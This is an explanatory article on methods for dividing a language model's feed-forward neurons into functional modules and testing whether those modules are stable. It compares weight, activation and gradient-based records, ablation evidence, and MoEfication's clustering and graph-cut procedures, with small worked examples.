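# Partitioning language model neurons into functional modules and testing whether the modules are stable

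## What it means to divide a model's neurons into modules

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. The hidden units of the feed-forward part are the model's neurons. A module is a proposed group of neurons with a shared function, such as doing arithmetic or choosing between "is" and "are". Several procedures now sort neurons into modules automatically, but it is hard to know whether the resulting groups reflect the organisation of the model or only the procedure.

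The idea of dividing a model's neurons into modules comes from neuroscience. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) borrows two signs of modularity from that field: each neuron works mainly for one function, and neurons with the same function sit together in a region on which that function depends. The second sign has to be adapted for language models, because the neurons of a transformer layer have no positions in space, and renumbering them doesn't change what the layer computes. A "region" of a language model is therefore a set of neurons that researchers have to identify.

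People divide neurons into modules partly because a few dozen groups are easier to explain than several hundred thousand neurons. If each module handled one skill, an engineer could edit that skill without changing the others, or prune the modules that a task does not need. An overseer could also monitor a module's activity for signs of a particular behaviour.

### The neuron as one term in a sum

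A feed-forward layer takes a vector $x$, the model's current representation of a token, and returns another vector of the same length. In the plain form the layer multiplies $x$ by a matrix of input weights $W^I$, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each of the results, and multiplies by a matrix of output weights $W^O$. Leaving out constant terms, one can write this as a sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W^O\sigma(W^I x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

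Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W^I$, $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W^O$, and $d_{ff}$ is the number of hidden units. Each term is one neuron, with input weights $w_i$, output weights $v_i$, and a scalar activation $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$. The neuron's whole contribution to the layer's output is $v_i$ scaled by this activation.

Many newer models use a gated form, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, set out alongside the plain one. Each neuron gets a second row of input weights $g_i$, and its activation becomes a product:

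$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}} \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

A gated layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but its activations behave differently. With ReLU, a common choice of $\sigma$ in plain layers, an activation is never negative and is often exactly zero. A gated activation can be strongly negative, so a method needs a rule for whether a large negative value counts as "active". Yu and colleagues take absolute values. Zhang and colleagues' grouping method worked only on ReLU models.

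A model's neuron count is its number of layers times the width $d_{ff}$. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 28 layers and a width of 8,960 for Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, and *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) lists the same dimensions for its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each of these small models therefore has 250,880 neurons. Qwen2-72B, with 80 layers of width 29,568, has about 2.4 million.

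Because the layer's output is a sum, its terms can be grouped in any way. The neurons in each module add up to one vector, and the modules' vectors add up to the original output. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they sorted the neurons of T5, a Google model, into groups without changing what the model computes. Because every grouping gives the same output, the sum provides no reason to prefer one over another. Modules can be added up this way only within a layer. A neuron in a later layer takes its input from what earlier neurons have added, so a module that spans several layers has no single sum of its own.

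Evidence for a grouping has to come from running the model, and researchers mostly use three methods to get it. They record activations, the numbers that neurons produce on given tokens. They compute attribution scores, which estimate how much a neuron influenced a single prediction, usually from a gradient (the rate at which the prediction would change if the activation changed slightly). They also ablate neurons, which means replacing their activations with zero, an average, or values from another input, and measure how the model's performance declines.

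### Two meanings of "function"

Saying that a neuron's function is to detect plurals can mean that the neuron is active when the text contains a plural, or that the model handles plurals worse without the neuron. The first meaning relates the neuron to the model's inputs, and the second to its outputs. A neuron can be active on plurals even if removing it doesn't make the model handle them worse.

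Take an invented layer that outputs two numbers, of which only the first bears on the choice between "is" and "are": the higher it is, the likelier "are" becomes. Neurons P and Q both have activation 3 after a plural noun and 0 after a singular one. P has output weights (2, 0) and Q has (0, 2). After "the keys", P adds (6, 0) and Q adds (0, 6). If we set Q to zero, the first number is still 6 and the model still prefers "are". If we set P to zero, the first number drops to 0 and the preference disappears. Yet the activation records of P and Q are identical, and any method that looks at activations alone will put them in the same module. (Q's contribution may matter for some other prediction. "No effect" only ever means no effect on the outputs that someone measured.)

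Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make the same point about subject–verb agreement: many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting the choice of verb. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) may provide an actual example. It looks for neurons selective for semantic roles (who did something, when, where and how). Removing the neurons selective for time lowered the score on time questions by 2.4% to 4.9%, while removing those selective for location or manner had almost no effect. However, the model was retrained on the task after the removal, so other neurons could have taken over, which weakens the evidence that the original model didn't use the location and manner neurons.

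The inputs that activate a unit can also differ in subject from the outputs it promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but promotes the concept of war when amplified. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two subjects, but knowing one would not let anyone guess the other. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, held fixed the activations of the individual neurons most selective for a concept. This degraded the model's text and did not bring out the concept.

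An experiment in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters for modules. They built groups of neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from several kinds of record and counted the prompts on which at least one group passed the same set of ablation tests. Groups built from activation times gradient passed on 9.9% of prompts. Groups built from the size of activations alone passed on 2.7%, slightly fewer than the 2.9% for groups with shuffled members. The comparison somewhat favors gradients, because they estimate the effect that the tests measure. The shuffled groups were also a demanding baseline, because their members came from groups that had already passed. Even so, strong activation at the same time is evidently a poor guide to which neurons jointly determine a prediction.

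The two meanings are somewhat related. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), ablating neurons selective for one sense of an ambiguous word had three to five times the effect of ablating matched random groups in models of up to 345 million parameters. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1. The absolute effects were tiny in all the models.

Redundancy is a further complication. If the invented layer also contained a neuron R that was an exact copy of P, removing P alone would leave the first number at 6 and the model would still output "are", even though P would be doing just what it did before. Shilov and colleagues found similar redundancy in a group of six neurons that makes the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six barely changed the prediction, while removing all six disrupted it badly. A group can therefore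 have a function in the second sense even when none of its members does, which is one reason to look for modules.

The meaning needed depends on the purpose. The first is enough for monitoring. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish seven kinds of prompt (coding, translation, ethics and so on) using only the average activity of ten modules in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It was right 73% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing. Modules from K-means, a standard clustering method, gave 72%, so this use hardly depends on finding the right modules. Editing and pruning are more demanding because they change the model, and a module that is merely active during arithmetic may be the wrong thing to change.

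### Partitions and looser groupings

Methods also differ in how they allow neurons to be grouped. The strictest form is a partition, which Yu and colleagues define as assigning every neuron to exactly one module, with no module left empty. An overlapping grouping also includes every neuron but allows a neuron to belong to more than one module. Other methods keep modules separate but leave some neurons unassigned.

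| Grouping | Rule | Example with neurons 1 to 6 | Number of assignments of N neurons to K modules | For N = 6, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | Each neuron in exactly one module | {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | $K^N$ | 64 |
| Separate modules, some neurons left out | Each neuron in one module or none | {1, 2} and {5, 6} | $(K+1)^N$ | 729 |
| Overlapping | Each neuron in any number of modules | {1, 2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} | $2^{KN}$ | 4,096 |

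(The counts include assignments that leave a module empty.)

A partition, which assigns each neuron to exactly one module, is the easiest division to work with but makes the strongest assumption. Yu and colleagues use one as a simplification, with each neuron's module representing its primary function. Many neurons probably have more than one function. Zhang and colleagues found that more neurons were good predictors of both factual knowledge and performance on language tasks in a trained model than in an untrained one. Han and colleagues identified the 0.1% most influential neurons for each of 46 tasks and measured the overlap between the sets. The shared neurons made up 12.9% of the two sets combined for tasks from the same domain, such as two kinds of arithmetic, and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. The domains are therefore fairly distinct, but a partition would have to assign each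 shared neuron to only one module.

A partition gives every neuron a label, including neurons that take part in almost everything or very little. Leaving some neurons out avoids this problem. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 neurons that ranked among the most influential in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept only groups of up to 128 neurons. They can therefore claim only that certain small groups exist, not how the rest of the model divides. Each run of their procedure still prevents groups from sharing neurons, which they note can separate neurons that work together. To reduce this problem, they pool the groups from six runs at different levels of detail.

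### Why nobody can check every grouping

Scoring every possible partition and keeping the best is possible only in principle, because there are too many partitions. Each neuron can go in any of $K$ modules, so $N$ neurons have $K^N$ possible assignments. Twenty neurons and three modules already give about 3.5 billion. Three hundred neurons and two modules give more assignments than there are atoms in the observable universe. For the 250,880 neurons of Qwen2.5-1.5B and ten modules, the count is a 1 followed by 250,880 zeros. Many of these assignments differ only in how the modules are numbered, but correcting for that divides the total by about 3.6 million, which removes only six or seven of the zeros.

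Every method therefore combines an objective, a formula that scores any grouping, with a heuristic, a procedure that searches for a high-scoring grouping while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Yu and colleagues' objective is higher when the neurons in each module are strongly active on the same samples of text, and it includes a multiplier that favors modules of similar size. Without that multiplier, the best score can go to one huge module and many tiny ones. Their heuristic goes through the neurons one at a time and moves each to the module where it raises the score most, then does the same for the text samples, and repeats until nothing moves. With ten modules, one pass over the neurons of the 1.5B model takes about 2.5 million score comparisons, which is feasible.

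The search can end at a grouping that no single move improves, even if making several moves at once would produce a better one. There are three separate claims to establish: that the search stops, that it would stop at the same grouping from another starting point, and that the grouping describes how the model works. The first is by far the easiest to establish.

### What a claim of modularity has to contain

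A clustering procedure will return groups even from random numbers, so finding groups is not evidence of modularity. A claim that neurons form modules also needs an objective for the grouping, a comparison with random groups, an intervention on the model, and a check that the same groups reappear when the analysis is repeated.

What counts as a module depends on the objective used to group the neurons. Neurons that are active together don't necessarily influence the same predictions, as in the example of P and Q, so a grouping can do well by one standard and badly by the other. A high score on an objective proves little by itself. For ten modules in the 1.5B model, Yu and colleagues' grouping scores about 50% higher on their objective than the best of five standard clustering methods, but those methods optimise other quantities. The result shows that the heuristic finds groupings that score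 well on the objective it was designed for.

Zhang and colleagues' work on T5 shows most clearly why random groups are needed for comparison. They divided the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and called an expert functional if it held more of a function's best-predicting neurons than expected by chance. For telling word senses apart, 33.8% of experts met this criterion, but so did 25.2% of random groups. The random groups' rate was high because the same neurons tend to do well on many word senses, and the statistical test assumed that they do not. The difference was much clearer for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, where 12.0% of experts and 0.7% of random groups met the criterion. For a fair comparison, a random group also has to match the real one in size and in the layers it draws on, and Shilov and colleagues shuffled their groups this way.

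Showing that a module has a function in the second sense requires an intervention. Zhang and colleagues added noise to about 3% of T5's experts, chosen for their relevance to a set of language tasks, and accuracy on those tasks fell to roughly the level of guessing. Removing enough of any model will break it, so the better experiments also measure performance on other tasks. When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons most important for one task, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Yu and colleagues report no such intervention, so their evidence for modules concerns only activity.

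To test stability, researchers change a choice that should matter little, such as the random starting point or the sample of text, and check whether the same groups return. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are sensitive to the data and to the level of detail they set. Yu and colleagues find modules for programming, mathematics and writing whether they ask for 10, 15 or 20 modules. This is suggestive, but a language model named the modules by summarising the texts on which each was most active. Two modules could both be named "programming" and share few neurons, so a stability test has to compare which neurons belong to each module.

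## Choosing what to record about each neuron

A grouping procedure starts from a table with one row of numbers per neuron and puts neurons with similar rows together. The numbers can be the neuron's weights, its activations on a set of texts, or estimates of how much it influenced the model's predictions. Two neurons can look identical in one of these records and unrelated in another, so the choice of record affects which neurons are grouped into the same module.

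### Weights

Comparing weights requires no text at all. Neurons in the same layer all receive the same vector $x$, so one can check whether two of them have input weights that point in the same direction, for instance with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_i, w_j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}$$

In a plain ReLU layer without constant terms, two neurons with a similarity of 1 have proportional activations on every input. Grouping neurons by this similarity assumes that neurons with the same function respond to the same thing in $x$.

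Neurons can have related functions without meeting this condition. One neuron might respond to the word "def" and another to indented lines, so both would be active throughout Python code even if their input weights had nothing in common. Nor do similar input weights guarantee the same function. P and Q from the earlier example could have identical input weights, even though only P affected the choice of verb. Gated neurons are also harder to compare because each has two rows of input weights. Neurons in different layers receive different vectors, which makes it hard to interpret a similarity between a neuron in layer 3 and one in layer 20, so weight similarity is most natural for dividing a single layer.

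### Activation size

Activations show what a neuron does on real text, but a text has many tokens and the neuron produces a number for each. Yu and colleagues reduce these to one number per text by averaging their absolute values:

$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} |a_{ijt}|$$

Here $a_{ijt}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $t$ of text $j$, and $T_j$ is the number of tokens in the text. One could also take the largest absolute value, $\max_t |a_{ijt}|$.

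A neuron's average and maximum activation over a text can lead to very different rankings. Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens one neuron has an activation of 10 on a single token and 0 elsewhere, while another has 0.5 on every token. The average ranks the second neuron higher (0.5 against 0.1), and the maximum ranks the first higher (10 against 0.5). Averages favor neurons that track something lasting, such as the language or subject of a text, while maxima favor detectors of particular words. However, a single odd token can determine the maximum, and long texts are more likely to contain one.

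Both assume that a large activation means a large role, and this runs into a problem of scale. Take a gated neuron, multiply its input weights $w_i$ by 10 and divide its output weights $v_i$ by 10:

$$\sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(10\,w_i \cdot x)\,\frac{v_i}{10} = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)\,v_i$$

If a neuron's activation becomes ten times as large and its output weights are divided by ten, its contribution to the layer stays the same, so raw activation sizes are not comparable between neurons. One remedy is to multiply the size of the activation by the length of the output weight vector, $|a|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, which gives the size of the neuron's contribution to the layer. The other is to compare each neuron's activations only with each other.

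### Standardising each neuron

Standardising means subtracting a neuron's own average over all texts, $\mu_i$, and dividing by its own standard deviation, $\sigma_i$ (its typical distance from that average):

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\bar a_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

A value of 1 then means "one standard deviation more active than this neuron usually is". Three invented neurons, recorded on two mathematical texts and two poems, show how this changes which ones look alike:

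| Neuron | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

In the raw numbers, the rows for B and C are close (the straight-line distance between them is 4), and A's row is far from both (about 16 from B and 17 from C). A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would put B with C because both have small activations. After standardisation, the rows for A and B are identical, and C's row is at a distance of 4 from each. The algorithm now groups A with B, the two neurons that prefer mathematics.

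However, standardising treats all variation as equally important. A neuron with activations of 5.01, 5.01, 4.99 and 4.99 would also get the row 1, 1, −1, −1, although it barely distinguishes the texts. The result also depends on which texts are in the collection. Without the poems, all three neurons would be constant, so their standardised values would be undefined.

Yu and colleagues standardise in this way, but their appendix prints the formula as $(A_{i,j} - \sigma_{A_i})/\sigma_{A_i}$, with the standard deviation where they must have intended the mean. The preceding sentence introduces the mean, but the printed formula never uses it. One of their results also suggests that they subtracted the mean. When they applied spectral clustering, a standard method, to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and asked for five groups, the average activation within modules was 0.001. If every neuron's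 values average zero, a grouping that matches neurons to texts no better than chance should give about this average, whereas the printed formula would give it only by coincidence.

### Influence on the prediction

None of these records contains any information about what the model went on to predict. Shilov and colleagues use a score that does:

$$s_i(x) = \left| h_i \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h_i} \right|$$

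Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt $x$, and $\hat y$ is the model's most likely next token. The derivative is the rate at which the log probability of $\hat y$ changes with the activation. Removing the neuron would set $h_i$ to zero, so if the rate stayed constant, the log probability would fall by the activation times the rate. With an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.2, the estimated drop is 0.6, which would reduce the token's probability to about 55% of its original value.

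One run of the model and one backward pass (which computes the gradients) give this score for every neuron. Removing Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons one at a time would take that many runs for each prompt. The score also separates P from Q. Changing Q has no effect on the choice between "is" and "are", so Q's rate and score are both zero. The score also removes the problem of scale, because making an activation ten times as large makes the rate a tenth as large, so the score stays the same.

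The weak point is assuming that the rate is constant. When a model chooses between two words, the rate is proportional to $1 - p$, so every neuron's score shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain. The order of the neurons within a prompt stays the same, so taking the top few per layer, as Shilov and colleagues do, is safer than applying a fixed cutoff.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compare two more careful estimates. Integrated gradients takes the rate at several points between a baseline activation $h'_i$ and the actual one, and averages:

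$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i - h'_i)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\right|_{h'_i + \frac{k}{n}(h_i - h'_i)}$$

Here $m$ is any measure of how strongly the model favors one output over another, such as "are" over "is". They used ten steps, which required ten backward passes. The other method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed at the values they took on that input and calculates the rate in the resulting simplified model. RelP found better sets of neurons in almost all of their settings.

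The baseline $h'_i$ also determines what counts as influence. It can be zero, as in Shilov and colleagues' score, or the neuron's activation on a contrasting prompt. Han and colleagues use pairs of prompts such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and multiply $h_i - h'_i$ by a single gradient. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model can't add without it. The score therefore favors neurons that distinguish one answer from the other. Using a contrasting prompt removes most of the effect of topic, since the two prompts are nearly the same, but someone has to decide in advance which differences are interesting. Arora and colleagues repeated their experiments with a baseline of zero and no contrasting prompts, and the circuits of neurons they found were still small.

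### Eight scores on the same test

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores in all, including activation size, which produced groups that did no better than shuffled ones. For each score, they recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer on each of a million prompts. They used the same graph method each time to build groups of 2 to 128 neurons that often appeared together in these lists. Finally, they counted how many of 852,263 prompts the first 10,000 groups explained. A prompt counted as explained if at least one group passed the ablation tests on it.

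| What the score multiplies | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient of the top prediction alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output weights | 2.74% |
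| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Baseline: successful groups with their members shuffled within each layer | 2.91% |

(All scores use absolute values.)

The exact prediction used for the gradient makes little difference. Leaving out the activation worsens the results more, probably because the model can be very sensitive to a neuron whose activation is zero on a given prompt, even though removing that neuron changes nothing. Leaving out the gradient worsens the results by far the most.

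The activation-only scores lack information about the prediction, and this, rather than scale, seems to limit them. A neuron may be very active because the text is about chemistry, even when the next token is a closing bracket. Multiplying by the length of the output weights corrects for scale but raises the result only from 2.72% to 2.74%, and standardising lowers it slightly.

This is uncomfortable for methods that cluster activations. The score closest to the one Yu and colleagues use, standardised activation, came last.

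The comparison shows that activation records are poor for one purpose, in one model and with one way of building groups, so Yu and colleagues' modules aren't necessarily wrong. Their texts were instructions to a chat model rather than mostly web pages. When their 1.5-billion-parameter model is split into ten modules, each contains about 25,000 neurons on average, about 200 times the limit of 128, and the modules are supposed to correspond to broad kinds of text rather than to single predictions. Yu and colleagues also cluster each neuron's whole pattern across thousands of texts. Shilov and colleagues keep only the top five neurons in a layer, so a neuron with a moderate but reliable preference for code would rarely enter their data.

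### A check against known neurons

A score can also be tested on a case where the relevant neurons are already known from another method. According to Shilov and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out base-10 addition in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). The model uses these neurons both for sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays. To find them, Feucht and colleagues started from chosen arithmetic tasks, learned which directions in the model's internal representation controlled the answers, and selected the neurons whose output weights lined up with those directions.

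Shilov and colleagues took 256 prompts of each kind, averaged the activation-times-gradient score for every neuron in the layer, and looked at the top 40. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. The score finds relevant neurons far more often than chance would, since 40 neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would include about 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average.

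It also missed 11 of the 28 for addition, though the method that produced the list of 28 may have included neurons that matter little. The test was also somewhat easier than the real search for groups, because it averaged over 256 similar prompts, which smooths out noise. The search uses each prompt separately and keeps five neurons per layer, so at most five of the 28 can show up on any one prompt. The addition group that Shilov and colleagues eventually found has eight neurons across two layers.

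### Which prompts, and which tokens

Activations and attribution scores both depend on the input text. If the collection contains no Finnish, neurons that handle Finnish will have nothing distinctive in their records, and standardising those records will magnify any small fluctuations.

Shilov and colleagues used ten million prompts for their main search, half from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. They added about 470,000 more for particular behaviors, including program code, quiz questions, foreign-language grammar and switches between languages. The search doesn't require anyone to specify functions in advance, but they chose these extra prompts because the behaviors were already known to depend on few neurons.

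Yu and colleagues used 8,400 instructions, 1,200 from each of the seven categories their classifier had to tell apart, and set aside 1,400 for testing. They kept only instructions that fitted exactly one category, which makes the modules easier to interpret but also more likely to look separate. This excludes requests such as translating the comments in a program, which would have helped show whether the coding and translation neurons are distinct. Equal numbers per category also suit an objective that favors modules of similar size. Ordinary user requests would fit the categories much less neatly and be spread less evenly across them.

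Token position probably explains much of the difference between the two projects' findings. Shilov and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of each prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Many of their groups do something specific there, such as promoting "each" only where it begins the phrase "each other". Yu and colleagues average over every token in a text. Neurons that matter only after the word "an" almost vanish in that average, which leaves what stays constant through the text, namely its subject, language and genre. Their modules have names like "Creative Writing" and "Mathematics & Physics", whereas Shilov and colleagues classified only 9% of their groups as being about a topic.

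Each choice loses information. Averaging over tokens can't distinguish neurons that respond to a question from those that produce the answer. Scoring only the last token misses earlier processing. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons may process the 2 and the 5 when those tokens appear, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't connect these neurons to the ones that do the addition at the end.

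### Whether neurons are the right unit

All of this assumes that neurons are sensible units to group. Many researchers have doubted this because neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. The features interfere little with one another as long as few are present at once. If this explanation is right, a single neuron may serve unrelated features that belong in different modules, so it would be better to group the features themselves. They can be found by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

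In 2026, Arora and colleagues considerably strengthened the case for neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because researchers had looked for circuits (small sets of units that account for a behavior) among the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output, where the contributions of all the neurons are already added together. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. Learned features still had an advantage with integrated gradients as the scoring method, but switching to RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behavior almost perfectly.

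They also point out that learned features have their own defects. The dictionary never reproduces the model's activity exactly, so part of any circuit is an unexplained error term. One concept can split into several features. Following a model through training also requires more computation, because the dictionary was learned from one version of the model.

However, a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one job. The 200 neurons might do many other things on other texts. Agreement is also a simple behavior, and the test sentences followed four templates. Arora and colleagues studied a harder task, answering questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out by hand 23 whose descriptions made sense. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. For five of the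 six groups, changing the group's activations altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that some groups of neurons correspond to steps of reasoning, but selecting under a tenth of the neurons by their descriptions could easily make the whole circuit look neater than it is. Arora and colleagues say that circuits of this size need a principled method of clustering.

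Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, goes further in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. Its central result, as quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata explains apparent mixtures by saying that neurons grow offshoots. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings are connected, but someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated.

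The main dispute is about what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. His objection is reasonable, since a vague enough description can cover almost anything. The figures from different years are also hard to compare. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better tools explain some of the increase, but having one main meaning may also be an easier standard to meet.

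A description that predicts a neuron's activations on new text would be better evidence than one that only sounds plausible. *Neurons as an interpretable basis* (Tigges and colleagues, November 2026) provides some evidence of this kind for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to Shilov and colleagues, the paper's short descriptions predict and simulate the neurons' strong activations. This result doesn't cover weak activations, which also matter here because an average over all the tokens in a text includes them.

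A partition loses little by giving a neuron with several functions a single label if most of those functions are offshoots of a central one. If the functions are unrelated, the label is wrong much of the time, and it makes more sense to group learned features (into parcels, for instance). The evidence now favors using neurons as the units for behaviors such as agreement and fixed phrases, but it is much weaker for other behaviors. In Shilov and colleagues' full search, on about 90% of prompts, no small group of neurons explained even one layer's contribution, although some of those failures may be due to the search method.

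Cammarata's decision to count poles separately also matters in practice, because a gated neuron can have one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Yu and colleagues take absolute values, which merges the two jobs, and Shilov and colleagues' score does the same. Recording positive and negative activations in separate rows would avoid this but would double the size of the table.

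## Splitting a single layer into groups of equal size

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presented an early method for splitting a transformer's layers into modules, both to find out whether a layer's neurons form functional groups and to reduce the computation needed to run models. It started from the fact that most activations in ReLU models are exactly zero. In a 700-million-parameter version of T5, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the layer's output, so skipping it saves computation without changing the result.

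Skipping neurons one at a time saves little time, because finding out that an activation is zero requires computing it, and processors work fastest on whole blocks of numbers. The researchers therefore divided each layer into blocks, or experts, and trained a small network called a router to predict which experts each token would need. This imitates mixture-of-experts models, which have their experts and router in place before training. Experts of equal size are easier to compute in parallel. The researchers chose 32 neurons per expert as a compromise, since smaller experts make routing take more computation and larger ones contain more inactive neurons. T5-Large has 4,096 neurons in each layer, so each layer became 128 experts. Using only a quarter of the feed-forward parameters for each token made the model about twice as fast on a CPU and 1.2 times as fast on a GPU.

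Splitting a layer into experts saves computation when the neurons in each expert are active on the same tokens, because a few experts then cover most of the active neurons. The experts don't need functions that anyone could describe.

### Clustering the input weights

One way to find such groups uses no text. Balanced k-means looks for $K$ groups of equal size whose members have similar input weights:

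$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_K}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert w_i - \mu_k \rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } |C_k| = \frac{d_{ff}}{K} \text{ for every } k$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of neurons in group $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the average of their input weights. The algorithm picks $K$ starting centres and assigns an equal number of neurons to each, keeping the total squared distance as small as possible. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the assignment and this update until the groups stop changing. Unlike ordinary k-means, which assigns every neuron to its nearest centre, the balanced version assigns some neurons to a more distant centre because the nearest group is full.

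This method assumes that neurons with similar input weights will be active together. If the weight vectors have the same length, a small distance between two of them is equivalent to a high cosine similarity, so the method has the general weaknesses of weight records.

### Cutting a graph of co-activations

The other procedure in *MoEfication* measures joint activity directly. It treats each neuron as a node in a graph and gives the edge between neurons $n$ and $m$ the weight

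$$c(n,m) = \sum_{x} h_n(x)\, h_m(x)\, \mathbb{1}[h_n(x) > 0,\ h_m(x) > 0]$$

where $h_n(x)$ is the neuron's value on input $x$ before the ReLU. The last factor is 1 if both values are positive and 0 otherwise, so each input on which both neurons are active adds the product of their activations. An algorithm then cuts the graph into equal parts so that the edges running between parts have the smallest possible total weight.

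A layer of six invented neurons, recorded on four tokens, is small enough to cut by hand:

| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neurons 1 and 3 are both active on token a (2 × 1) and token b (1 × 2), so their edge has weight 4. The other edges work the same way:

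| Edge | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 3–6 | 4–5 | 4–6 | 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The total is 21. There are ten ways to divide six neurons into two groups of three. The division {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} cuts only the edges 3–5 and 3–6, which have a combined weight of 4. The next best division, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}, cuts edges with a combined weight of 8.

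Without the equal-size rule, the minimum cut would leave all six neurons in one group, since that cuts no edges. If two groups were required, it would separate neuron 4 from the rest, cutting edges with a total weight of 2. A partition also hides some relationships between neurons. Neuron 3 is active with neurons 5 and 6 on token d, but it can belong to only one group. The formula is also sensitive to scale, because making a neuron's activations ten times as large multiplies the weights of all its edges by ten.

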